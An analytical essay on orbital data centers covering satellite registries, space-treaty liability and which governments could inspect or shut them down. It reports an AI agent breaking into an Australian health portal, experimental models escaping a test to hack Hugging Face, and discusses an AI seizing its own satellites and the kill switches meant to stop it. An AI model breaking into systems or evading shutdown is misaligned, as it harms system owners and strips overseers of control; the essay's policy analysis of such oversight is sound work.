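In 2021 Rwanda filed with the ITU for 327,320 satellites, far more than Tonga had ever sought. Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* (2021) reports that an earlier Rwandan filing that August had failed. Forrester's *Wyler behind Rwanda's 300,000 satellite plan* (2021) attributes the plan to Greg Wyler, an American entrepreneur who had founded the satellite companies O3b and OneWeb.

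Rwanda's space agency promoted its speed as an advantage. According to Space Intel Report, the agency's chief strategy officer, Joseph Abakunda, called the country's regulation "alive and competitive on the global scale," and the agency contrasted its filing with SpaceX's failure to win full American approval for nearly 30,000 satellites. This is the clearest sign so far of a small state competing for constellations. But *Rwanda still wants 300,000+ satellites* (Forrester, 2022) reports that another Rwandan official said in June 2022 that the country wanted strict safety and debris rules for the project. Under the ITU's seven-year rule, the first satellite has to be working by about October 2028.

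SpaceX has also used Tonga. In October 2023 the ITU recorded a Tongan filing for 29,988 satellites at altitudes of 350 to 614 kilometers, in a network named ESIAFI II after the old placeholder. De Selding writes in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home* that this was believed to be the company's first filing through Tonga. At first the ITU's website mentioned only Tonga. According to Mezha.Media, the ITU later confirmed that SpaceX was behind the filing but could not say whether it meant additional satellites. SpaceX may only have been claiming more frequencies for satellites it already planned.

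### A radio filing is not a registration

None of these filings put a satellite under Tongan or Rwandan law. Three separate steps connect a satellite to a government, and a different government can take each one.

| Step | Who can take it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Radio filing | Any ITU member | Reserves a place in the queue for frequencies and orbits |
| Registration | One of the launching states | Gives that state jurisdiction and control over the satellite |
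| Authorization | The state responsible for the operator's activities | Permits the operator to act, under continuing supervision |

Tonga rented out orbital positions and frequencies through Tongasat, which Van Fossen describes as offering a flag of convenience for satellites. That fairly describes the business but not the law, because a radio filing, unlike a ship's flag, does not determine whose law applies on board.

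Filing through a second country may get an American company a better place in the queue, but the company still needs American approval to operate its satellites. SpaceX could file through Tonga without asking Tonga to register its satellites, but it later had to ask the FCC for permission to operate another 7,500 Starlink satellites. The FCC ruled on that request in January 2026.

### The argument that satellites will follow ships

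The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology policy site, warns that companies may put orbital data centers under flags of convenience and wants Congress to prevent it. The argument is that a registry costs little to run, and fees that a large country would hardly notice can matter a great deal to a government like Tonga's. A state that competes for fees has a reason not to scrutinize companies closely. It is also unlikely to have the staff or equipment to find out what a foreign company computes on a satellite. If it became stricter, the company could move to another registry, as shipowners do.

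The last step is only partly right. A ship can change its flag in a few days, but only a launching state can register a satellite, so the operator has to choose a registry before launch. It could still move a whole constellation gradually by registering each replacement satellite elsewhere, which would take up to about five years if satellites last that long.

An operator would gain less from a permissive registry than a shipowner does, because most rules on AI and personal data depend on where the company or its customers are. Registration does matter for American patents and for orders that only the state of registry can give. It would matter much more if governments adopted the rule proposed in Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), under which only the law of the satellite's flag state would apply to data in orbit.

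American companies also currently have little reason to leave, since the FCC approved Starmind within ten months and did not regulate the computing. Rwanda would find it harder to boast of its speed today. European companies that want to avoid stricter rules at home may find the United States an attractive place to register.

### What stands in the way

Satellite operators have fewer launch providers to choose from than shipowners have shipyards. Only about a dozen countries can put a satellite into orbit, and SpaceX made about half of the world's orbital launches in 2025. If a Rwandan company bought a launch from a site in Texas, the United States would have to agree to Rwanda registering the satellite, and the FAA could block the satellite in its payload review. Using a Chinese rocket would avoid that review, but sending advanced American chips to a Chinese launch site requires an export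 license.

**American licensing abroad.** Under the federal launch statute, US citizens and companies organized under US law need a license to launch anywhere in the world. Rocket Lab is an American company, so it needs FAA licenses for its launches from New Zealand. A foreign company under American control generally needs no license to launch from another country's territory, unless that country and the United States have agreed that American law will apply.

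The company that launches a rocket must get the launch license. An American satellite owner that buys a ride on an Indian rocket does not need one, but it still needs permission from the FCC. In 2017 the FCC refused to license four tiny satellites built by Swarm, a California start-up, because it feared that they would be too small to track. Swarm had them launched from India in January 2018 anyway. The FCC investigated, and Swarm agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. The FCC had not prevented the launch, but Swarm could not ignore the agency because it needed approval for its future satellites.

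A satellite with a foreign license needs the FCC's permission to serve American customers by radio. In the 1990s, a rival American company tried to use this power against Tonga by asking the FCC to refuse approval for ground stations that would use satellites in Tonga's orbital positions. The FCC has less control over an operator that sends its data to the ground by laser, but a government could still forbid its companies to buy the service.

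Money is probably a bigger obstacle. A large orbital data center would cost billions of dollars, and people investing that much want courts that will protect their property. The histories of HavenCo and Rimsat would not reassure them. Rimsat was close to collapse in 1993 when a Malaysian businessman paid $38 million for 45 percent of it. Within two years, his family company was suing other investors in Rimsat and Tongasat for $130 million, alleging they had deceived him.

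A state that registers a satellite is exposed, as a launching state, to claims for damage the satellite causes, even after the operator sells it or goes bankrupt. A flag state at sea does not take this risk. When a Liberian-registered tanker spills oil, the claims go mainly to the owner and its insurers. For Tonga, whose economy produces about half a billion dollars a year, one serious satellite collision could cost far more than the country had earned in fees.

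This should make a careful government demand insurance and check the operator's plans, which would make its registry less convenient. A reckless government might take the fees and assume it would never have to pay, but victims would then seek compensation from the other launching states. If the satellite had taken off from Texas, the United States would be one of them, so it has its own reason to check who registers the satellites it helps to launch.

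### Who could shop for a registry

SpaceX, Google, Starcloud and Blue Origin have little to gain from registering their satellites abroad. They are American companies with American staff and many American customers. Foreign registration might free them from some patent claims, but the American government could still order their managers to change what the satellites do.

A European or Gulf company has more choice, especially before it has built anything. A French start-up could move its headquarters to Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates or the United States and have its satellites registered there. All three states have working courts and regulators, and European rules would still apply to whatever the company sold in Europe. This seems the most likely form of jurisdiction shopping, and it could put pressure on governments to loosen their licensing rules even if no state stopped regulating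 operators.

The operator best placed to use a truly lax registry would be small and privately funded, with its owners, staff and customers outside the large markets. It would also need a launch provider that did little to vet its customers. Such a company could host pirated films or run an openly available AI model for customers that other providers had turned away. It would have trouble getting enough chips and launches to train a leading model.

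Government-backed projects such as China's Three-Body constellation do not need to register abroad. Their own governments launch and register the satellites, and can make the rules as light as they like.

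## Who answers for harm done from orbit?

If a satellite falls on a house in India, the states that launched it must pay for the damage, even if nobody was careless. But if an AI model on a satellite in orbit leaks an Indian patient's medical records, the launching states probably owe nothing under the space treaties. The patient would have to sue the companies involved, much as if the computer were in a Texas data center.

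### Responsibility and liability

Under international law, a state is responsible when it breaks an obligation to other states, and it must then stop the breach and repair the harm. A state is liable when it has to pay for damage, whether or not it broke a rule. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their companies' activities in space (Article VI), and launching states are liable for damage caused by their space objects (Article VII). The treaty does not explain how the two articles relate, as the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out.

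The two duties can fall on different states. If an American company sells an orbiting satellite to a Brazilian company, Brazil becomes responsible for it, but the United States remains liable.

On the ground, a state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directed or controlled that conduct. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty goes further for activities in space, but lawyers disagree about how far. Some think it makes anything a company does there the state's own act, while others think a state is at fault only if it fails to authorize and supervise the company properly. On either reading, another government has to show a breach of an international obligation, and a company that mishandles a customer's data usually breaks only national law.

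A cyberattack that shut down another country's power grid might be different, because a government that did this itself would probably violate international law. If the attack came from a company's satellite, the victim state could argue that Article VI makes the company's government responsible. The victim state could not make that argument if the company had attacked from Texas.

### What launching states must pay for

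The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, sets the detailed rules on payment. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant does not have to prove fault. The launching state pays less if it shows that the claimant's side caused the damage on purpose or by gross negligence. For damage to another state's satellite in space, a launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault.

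If France and the United States jointly launch a satellite that falls on a village in India, India can claim full compensation from either country, and the two can then divide the cost between themselves.

The villagers cannot bring a claim under the Convention themselves. India has to present it for them through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and may decide that good relations with Washington matter more. If a year of negotiation doesn't settle the claim, either government can ask for a three-member commission, but the commission's award is binding only if both have agreed to that.

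The Convention also excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals, so an American farmer hit by the same debris would have to go to court. It excludes foreigners too while they are taking part in operating the satellite, and they might include a French client that ran its own computer on board.

Fault is hard to prove in a collision. In 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026) reports that no established rule determined which satellite should move, or how high the risk must be before one does. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite and a working American one, Iridium 33, destroyed each other in a collision, and neither government is known to have made a claim under the Convention.

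### Cosmos 954

The best-known claim concerns Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor. On January 24, 1978, it broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canadian and American teams searched for months, at a cost to Canada of nearly C$14 million. Canada limited its claim to the extra costs of the crash, and in January 1979 asked the Soviet Union for C$6,041,174.70.

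The debris had not injured anyone or hit a building. Canada argued that radioactive material had damaged property by making land unfit for use. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without admitting liability. The settlement therefore left open whether the cost of cleaning up contamination counts as damage under the Convention. It also took more than three years, although everyone knew whose satellite it was.

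### Can an AI model cause "damage"?

The Convention's definition of damage covers death, injury, "other impairment of health", and loss of or damage to property. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* traces the wording to proposals the United States made in September 1962. Few satellites had flown by then, and the obvious danger was falling debris.

| What a model on the satellite does | Is the harm in the definition? |
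|---|---|
| Leaks medical records | No |
| Makes a false statement that ruins someone's reputation | No |
| Copies a company's secret files | No |
| Deletes a company's data | Only if data counts as property |
| Disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Yes |
| Makes a factory's machines destroy themselves | Yes |

In the last two cases, a claimant must also show that the satellite caused the damage. Suppose a navigation satellite sends a wrong signal, and an aircraft that relies on it hits a mountain. The deaths are damage, but lawyers have long debated whether the satellite caused them, since it never touched the aircraft.

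Those who would make the launching state pay point out that the Convention requires damage "caused by" a space object and does not mention contact. The term "space object" includes component parts, such as the transmitter, and the preamble calls for "full and equitable" compensation for victims. Opponents reply that the drafters had crashes in mind. They argue that absolute liability makes sense for falling objects because people on the ground cannot protect themselves, whereas a pilot can check a signal against other instruments. No claims commission has decided the question.

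A claim over a model's output would be weaker than one over a navigation signal. Satellite navigation depends on the satellite being in space, but a model could produce the same output in Dallas. On the broad reading, the US government would be absolutely liable for a fatal cyberattack abroad if a company ran the model in orbit, and would owe nothing under the Convention if the company ran it in Dallas. It is hard to believe that governments agreed to this in 1972, so the narrow reading seems better for AI. (If a model steered its satellite into another one, the ordinary rule on collisions would apply.)

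Lupi and de Sá e Frade also think the space treaties were designed for physical damage. They expect a data center's losses to come mostly from data breaches, interruptions and lost files.

### Suing the operator

Sharma asks in JURIST which regulator could issue a warrant if a data breach occurs 500 kilometers above the Earth. A regulator in the country where the affected people live will usually have grounds to act, and those people may be able to sue there too. The Convention also leaves them free to sue in the courts of a launching state, but their government cannot then bring a claim under the Convention for the same damage.

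When the harm happens on the ground, a court can usually tell which country's law applies. Under the Rome II regulation, courts in most EU countries generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever its cause was. If a model in orbit wrecks a factory in Lyon, French law applies.

Rome II leaves out defamation and privacy, for which each country has its own rules. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), a Melbourne businessman sued over an article on an American publisher's servers in New Jersey. Australia's High Court held that the defamation occurred in Victoria, where readers had downloaded the article. The same reasoning would cover a chatbot's answer that someone in Melbourne received from a satellite.

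Enforcing such a judgment in the United States could be as hard as it was in the Yahoo case. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that do not meet American standards for protecting free speech.

The choice of law is much harder when the damage happens in orbit. Suppose a Japanese satellite hits an American one and destroys the only copy of a French client's data. The damage occurred in no country, so Rome II's main rule does not settle which law applies. A court might treat the destroyed satellite like a ship and apply American law because it was registered in the United States, or it might apply Japanese law because the Japanese operator was careless. French law is a weaker candidate, because Rome II disregards indirect consequences such as the client's loss of income in France. If the Japanese side was at fault, the French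 government could claim for the client's hardware under the Convention and might try to add the value of the data.

Companies can settle many of these questions in advance by contract. Foley Hoag reports that satellite agreements often contain cross-waivers, under which each party bears its own losses, and that companies often choose arbitration over national courts. Insurance may cover some of the remaining losses, although Jones Walker reports that insurers already exclude or limit cover in low Earth orbit because of collision risk.

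A contract does not bind the patient whose records leak, because the patient never signed it. For some kinds of harm, European consumers will have another option under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI systems put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats the destruction or corruption of people's private data as damage, and victims have to prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless.

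### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

A recent break-in by an AI agent shows how a government deals with this kind of harm when no satellite is involved. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that early on June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance program, Medicare. The agent ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

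Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia noticed the email a day later.

Australia had jurisdiction because the agent had broken into an Australian government system. Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorized access to restricted data and covers messages that someone abroad sends into the country, even from a moving location. The code would therefore apply to an attack from a satellite, just as it would to one from a data center in Texas.

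Intent is the bigger problem. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot intend anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI or an employee had the necessary intention and knowledge, which would be very difficult if nobody had directed or foreseen the break-in. Australian courts can attribute intent to a company whose culture tolerated an offense, but weak supervision of an agent may not be enough. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, still wanted a prosecution because he thought OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach.

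Nobody has tested these arguments in court. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. It is uncertain whether the agent broke any current law. The same article states that it did not, but ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law.

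The government instead complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a rapid review. OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On November 10, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is only to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said national standards would require companies to notify the government.

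Australia also plans a new AI regulator and is considering a "failure to prevent" offense. This could make prosecution easier, because guilt would probably depend on the company's precautions rather than on anyone's intent.

The location of OpenAI's computers does not seem to have affected any of these decisions. Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reviewed its own records and sent the email. Australia probably could not have obtained those records through its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, which bars it from targeting Americans, including American companies.

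If the agent had run on an American satellite, Australia would have had the same criminal law and would still have needed OpenAI's cooperation. It could also have complained to the US government under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. But it would have had no realistic claim under the Liability Convention, because copied statistics and a small test file do not count as damage to people or property.

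### Ali on falling satellites and strained treaties

Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London argues that orbital data centers strain the treaties' rules on responsibility, liability and registration all at once. He says governments designed these rules for a few physical objects that states launched for public purposes, while most active satellites now belong to a single private company. The abstract of his paper, *The Cloud Above the Clouds*, appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026).

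Ali is most persuasive about satellites that fall on countries that did not launch them. The Convention provides for payment after an accident, but it sets no limit on the risk. American guidelines accept a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that a satellite's debris will hurt or kill someone when it comes down. If a million satellites each lasted five years, 200,000 would come down every year. If each posed the maximum risk the guidelines accept, the expected number of casualties would be 20 a year. The real number should be much lower if the satellites burn up almost completely, as operators intend, but a constellation could still be dangerous even if every satellite in it met the standard.

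Ali therefore proposes setting safety standards for whole systems and notifying the countries that satellites fly over. *Who Owns Outer Space?* likewise recommends evaluating a system of thousands of satellites as a whole.

He is less convincing about data, because registering a satellite in a different country would not free its operator from the GDPR or most AI law. He warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which the choice of registry, rather than the location of users, determines which law governs the world's data. To prevent this, he would require a genuine link between a satellite and its state of registry, and add rules on which law applies to data processed in orbit.

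Ali also proposes a compensation fund that would cover more than physical damage. It could help a patient whose records leaked from a satellite if the operator was bankrupt or had no assets that a court could reach. But it would pay nothing to a patient who suffered the same loss because of a leak from a bankrupt data center in Texas. A fund for harm done by AI systems would make more sense if it covered both patients.

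## Which governments could inspect or shut down computers in orbit?

To prevent harm rather than compensate for it afterward, a government has to find out what a computer is doing and, if necessary, stop it. It cannot send police to a satellite or cut off its electricity, so it has to act through what the satellite depends on, such as rockets, radio links and a company with staff on Earth.

### Leicht's argument

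In August 2026 Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that data centers are the part of AI that governments can physically reach. Software crosses borders easily and technology companies can move, but a data center stays where it is. A government can tax it, protesters can block its construction, and soldiers can enter it in an emergency. Leicht asked what would happen to AI policy if much of the world's computing moved to orbit in the 2030s, though he acknowledged this may never happen.

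Leicht expects governments to lose much of their power over computers that are already running. Satellites launched from American sites would remain subject to American law, and so would the companies that run them. But if a company ignored an order, or an AI system on the satellites stopped responding to commands from Earth, he thinks officials could only shoot the satellites down or hope that the company still cared about court orders.

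That choice is too stark when a company disobeys, because the United States could freeze its bank accounts, arrest its managers or seize its control center. Leicht's argument is much stronger for an AI system that has taken control of its own satellites. Arresting the owners would not stop it, whereas someone could still turn off the power to a data center on the ground.

Leicht also expects political control to become more concentrated. Any county, state or foreign country that hosts a data center today has some influence over its owner. If data centers move to orbit, this influence would pass to the federal agencies that regulate spaceflight and to a handful of launch sites. He suggests that by 2031 the chairman of the FCC and the mayor of Starbase could be among the most influential people in AI. Starbase is the Texas town around SpaceX's launch site, with about 500 residents and more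 than 4,000 SpaceX workers.

The mayor is a SpaceX executive, so he is unlikely to restrain the company, and the FAA, not the mayor, licenses the launches. Leicht is more convincing about local protesters. They can now stop a data center by persuading a county board, but they would have to persuade Congress to stop a constellation, and Congress can more easily ignore local anger.

### No right to inspect a satellite

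The Outer Space Treaty gives states no right to visit one another's satellites in orbit. Article XII lets them visit one another's facilities only "on the Moon and other celestial bodies". If an American company built a data center on the Moon, China could send representatives to see it after giving reasonable notice, as long as China opened its own lunar facilities to Americans.

The treaty's rules on weapons may explain the difference. Article IV bans all military bases and weapons tests on the Moon, so states had reason to want visits there. In orbit it bans only nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and both superpowers were already flying spy satellites that they did not want anyone to examine.

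Other articles let a foreign government ask for information without guaranteeing an answer. Under Article X, a state may ask to observe the flight of another state's space objects, but the other state only has to consider the request. Under Article XI, states must publish the nature and results of their activities only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which lets them withhold a lot. Article IX allows a state to request consultations if it believes that another state's planned activity could seriously interfere with its own use of space. Launching a constellation of a million satellites might qualify because of the collision risk, but running an AI model on one of them probably would not.

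Governments can use telescopes and radar to determine a satellite's size and orbit from outside. Forethought reports that China, Russia and the United States are also developing spacecraft that can approach other satellites to inspect them. An observer could estimate from a satellite's solar panels how much computing it can do, but could not see which model it was running or for whom.

After launch, even the state of registry depends on the data that the company and the satellite send.

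### Who holds which lever

The table shows what different governments could do about a fleet that an American company launches from Texas and the United States registers. (The EU has its own rockets, but they give it no say over this fleet.)

| Lever | State of registry (United States) | Another space power (China) | Large market (EU) | State with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and parts | Controls exports, but a launch is not one | Could restrict solar panels | Some influence through Dutch chipmaking machines | None |
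| Launch | Can refuse a license | None | None | None |
| Radio license | Can refuse or revoke it | Can refuse service at home | Member states can refuse service at home | Can refuse service at home |
| Ground stations | Can close those on its soil | Can close any on its soil | Member states can close those on their soil | Can close any on its soil |
| Company and staff | Can give orders, impose fines and make arrests | Only people and assets in China | Only people and assets in the EU | Usually none |
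| Market access | Strong | Strong if the company sells there | Strong | Weak |
| Force | Anti-satellite weapons, as a last resort | Anti-satellite weapons | Mostly jamming | Jamming at most |

**Chips and parts.** American export controls would not stop this fleet, because a launch is not an export. China has some influence over other parts because, according to Leicht, it more or less monopolizes the supply chain for solar panels, which an orbital data center needs in huge quantities. China could therefore slow an American constellation by restricting panel exports, at least until factories elsewhere could make enough.

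The FAA could limit orbital computing by keeping its current cap on Starship launches. Its site approvals allow 145 a year, which Forethought estimates would put only about half a gigawatt of computing into orbit annually. SpaceX, which also runs an AI business, could refuse to launch rivals' satellites without any government's involvement. Forethought sees no other rocket on track to make large orbital data centers affordable in the next few years.

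### How quickly a fleet shrinks without launches

Satellites already in orbit would keep operating if launches stopped. Suppose the company keeps 4,000 satellites in orbit, each lasting five years, and launches 800 replacements a year. If 9 percent of the working chips fail each year, a satellite has 0.91ᵗ of its original compute left after *t* years.

Adding up satellites of every age from zero to five years gives a total proportional to 1 − 0.91⁵. If the FAA then stopped all launches, the youngest satellite would be two years old after two years, and the total would be proportional to 0.91² − 0.91⁵. The share of the fleet's compute that remained would be:

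(0.91² − 0.91⁵) / (1 − 0.91⁵) = (0.828 − 0.624) / (1 − 0.624) ≈ 0.54

The company would still have about 54 percent of its compute. Most of the loss would come from retirements, which would reduce the fleet to 2,400 satellites, or 60 percent. The remaining satellites would also be older on average and have more dead chips.

By the same formula, 98 percent of the compute would be left after a month, 76 percent after a year and 34 percent after three years. The decline would be even slower if the company had launched all its satellites just before the ban, which would leave 83 percent (0.91²) after two years, or if it kept old satellites running past their planned retirement. The inputs are uncertain because Forethought takes the five-year life from Starlink satellites and the failure rate from one of Meta's computing clusters on the ground.

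A launch ban would therefore do little in an emergency. It would put more pressure on a company that had promised its investors growth, especially since competitors on the ground could keep installing better chips.

### Radio, ground stations, staff and customers

**Radio.** To stop interference, the ITU's *Space services* requires satellites to carry devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" when the rules call for it. In a 2003 circular, the ITU warned that designers might not be building these devices in systematically. The United States has a similar rule, *Cessation of emissions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which was still in force in February 2026. In July 2026, the FCC voted to overhaul many of its older satellite rules.

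These rules set a precedent for requiring a shutdown device before launch, but they do not cover the chips. A satellite that stopped transmitting by radio could keep computing and exchange data by laser.

Governments can still use radio licensing to limit which customers receive the results. Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* reports that Starmind will connect by laser to SpaceX's Starlink network, which reaches its users by radio. Starlink needs permission to serve each country, so India could refuse permission and keep Starmind's answers from reaching Starlink users there, but the satellites would keep working for everyone else.

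Leicht doubts that ground stations give governments much lasting influence, because an operator that loses one can use another. This seems right for a fleet linked by laser, which can send its data down wherever a station is still open. Losing a station would disrupt a small fleet without such links more. NSDPI reports that China is building tracking and command stations in Africa, South America and elsewhere. A host government could close one, though China would have others.

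A control center is harder to replace than an antenna because its staff have the codes that control the satellites. Only the United States could seize this American fleet's control center without another government's permission, unless the company had put the center abroad.

The United States would have much less influence over a Chinese satellite fleet. Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit* describes an orbital cloud that the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has put into regular operation. The university says the service has handled hundreds of computing requests for more than 100 users. Its managers and control center are presumably in China, where an American court order would have no force.

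**The company and its staff.** A company's home government can often influence it without a court order. The Lowy Institute article reports that SpaceX, Blue Origin, Starcloud and another American space company withdrew from a French space summit in September 2026, reportedly under pressure from the Trump administration. Leicht expects staff to matter less as AI agents take over research and development. But as long as people own the company and control its satellites, the government can threaten them with fines or prison.

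**Market access.** The EU could ban the company from selling to Europeans, which would cost it money but would not shut down its computers. Leicht expects this influence to weaken too, as AI companies come to rely on fewer, larger customers. A ban would not affect a company that used its satellites only for its own research.

### A switch built in before launch

Leicht concludes that governments should not let companies put large amounts of computing in orbit without remote oversight and a reliable way to shut it down. Governments would have to require both before launch, since nobody can visit the satellites afterwards to add hardware. He also suggests a dead man's switch, which would stop the computers unless they kept receiving permission to continue. An AI system could not escape such a switch just by cutting off contact with Earth.

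A dead man's switch also stops the computers when contact fails for some other reason, such as a cyberattack. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by attacking the ground network of the satellite operator Viasat. A similar attack on the system that sends the permissions could shut down a whole constellation. Allowing more time between permissions would reduce this risk but also give a runaway system longer to act.

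Congress is considering a shutdown law for AI in general. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

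Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended behavior caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. A company that defied it could face fines of $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

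These conditions do not depend on where the chips are, so the bill would presumably apply to a model in orbit. But the company would carry out the shutdown itself, and officials would check afterwards through audits and on-site inspections. For a satellite, inspectors could visit only the control center. The bill would probably not cover a company that only rented out satellites.

Leicht's switch would give governments more power than the bill does, because he wants the controlling governments to hold the switch themselves. The bill does not give Homeland Security direct access to a company's servers. Leicht's switch could work even if a company refused to obey, but a government could also use it to cut off a political opponent or a foreign country.

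Leicht calls such oversight "tremendously power-concentrating" and warns against giving it to an unconstrained executive. He thinks officials will use whatever authority over AI they hold, and cites a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in which the Pentagon used its power to designate companies a supply-chain risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a government power to order shutdowns was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve emergencies. He also fears that companies would meet the official standard and stop competing on safety.

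Thierer's objection is weaker for satellites than for data centers in Texas, where the government can cut the power without any new device. Congress could limit abuse of a satellite's switch by requiring a judge's approval to use it, or by splitting control of it between two independent bodies. Either safeguard would slow the response, so Congress would have to allow an exception for real emergencies, and that exception would be the part most open to abuse.

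### Shooting satellites down

Leicht's most controversial proposal is that countries should build anti-satellite weapons if computing moves to orbit. He compares a reckless attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, to launching a missile whose purpose is unclear. A rival might decide it had to strike. He thinks the threat of a strike could deter such attempts, but only if the rival could destroy the computers.

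He thinks attackers have the advantage because nobody can hide a satellite or put it in a bunker. Forethought agrees that orbital data centers are easier to destroy than those on the ground, but thinks the defender probably has the advantage when the target is a whole constellation. An anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars. In Forethought's median case, a gigawatt of orbital computing costs $35 billion, or about $9 million each if it takes 4,000 satellites. Even at $20 million a missile, destroying all 4,000 one at a time would cost $80 billion.

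An attacker could do much more damage with debris. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a 2007 test, it created more than 3,000 trackable pieces, many of which are still in orbit. Debris from a few strikes could hit other satellites, and in the worst case those collisions would set off more until the orbit became unusable, a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome.

Leicht thinks the threat of Kessler syndrome is useful for deterrence because it would do the most harm to the country with the most satellites. It would also hurt countries that were not involved in the dispute and depend on satellites for weather forecasts and communications. He concedes that building these weapons on a large scale could make satellites hard to insure and might ruin the prospects of orbital computing altogether.

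Shooting down the satellites in peacetime would also almost certainly be illegal, unless the AI model being trained on them was about to be used in an armed attack. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization, and training a model is not an armed attack.

Jamming creates no debris and more countries can do it, but its effect is mostly local. Forethought reports that in 2026 Iranian jamming raised the share of data lost on Starlink connections to more than 80 percent. SpaceX reduced this to about 10 percent in some areas but did not fully restore service. Jamming like this could keep people in Iran from using an orbital computer without stopping the computer itself.

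### Orbital data centers in wartime

Another Lowy Institute article describes drone attacks on data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. It calls on governments to settle the wartime status of orbital data centers before companies deploy them.

The general rules on attacking satellites are hard to apply. States must follow international law in space, and most lawyers think this includes the law of armed conflict. That law allows attacks only on military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A satellite used to pick targets for an army is therefore a military objective, while one used only to answer questions for online shops is a civilian object.

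Many orbital data centers could do both military and civilian work. On the usual view, an enemy may attack a satellite with mixed uses unless the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But an attacker can't see what work a satellite is doing, and a scheduler could move a military task to another satellite before a missile arrived. The attacker might then treat the whole constellation as a target. In 2022, a Russian diplomat told the UN that commercial satellites used to help Ukraine could become legitimate targets.

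The Lowy article argues that a purely civilian orbital data center should not get the same treatment as one that supports battlefield command. Operators could make the two easier to tell apart by keeping military work on separate satellites and announcing which ones they were. Armies would dislike this because it would show an enemy which satellites to attack. The announcement would help protect civilian satellites only if attackers believed it.

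Debris complicates the judgment about civilian harm. If a strike kills nobody but leaves fragments that destroy a neutral country's weather satellite three years later, it is unclear how much of that harm the attacker should have considered beforehand. Compensation is uncertain too. The Liability Convention makes a launching state liable for damage in orbit only if it was at fault, and most of the fragments would come from the targeted satellite, whose launching state was the victim of the attack. The neutral country would have a better case against the attacker, but it might have to rely on the general law of state responsibility, and it would first have to show whose debris hit its satellite.

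The article also recommends that states, cloud companies and satellite operators set up crisis communication channels, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack. These channels would be useful even if governments never agreed on what counts as a civilian satellite.

### What states without rockets would lose

The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* argues that companies from a few rich countries could fill the most useful orbits before poorer countries, which it calls the Global South, can launch anything. Everyone else would also depend on those companies for computing. By 2025, low orbit held more than 24,000 tracked objects, 76 percent more than in 2019. The article calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centers until governments agree on international rules.

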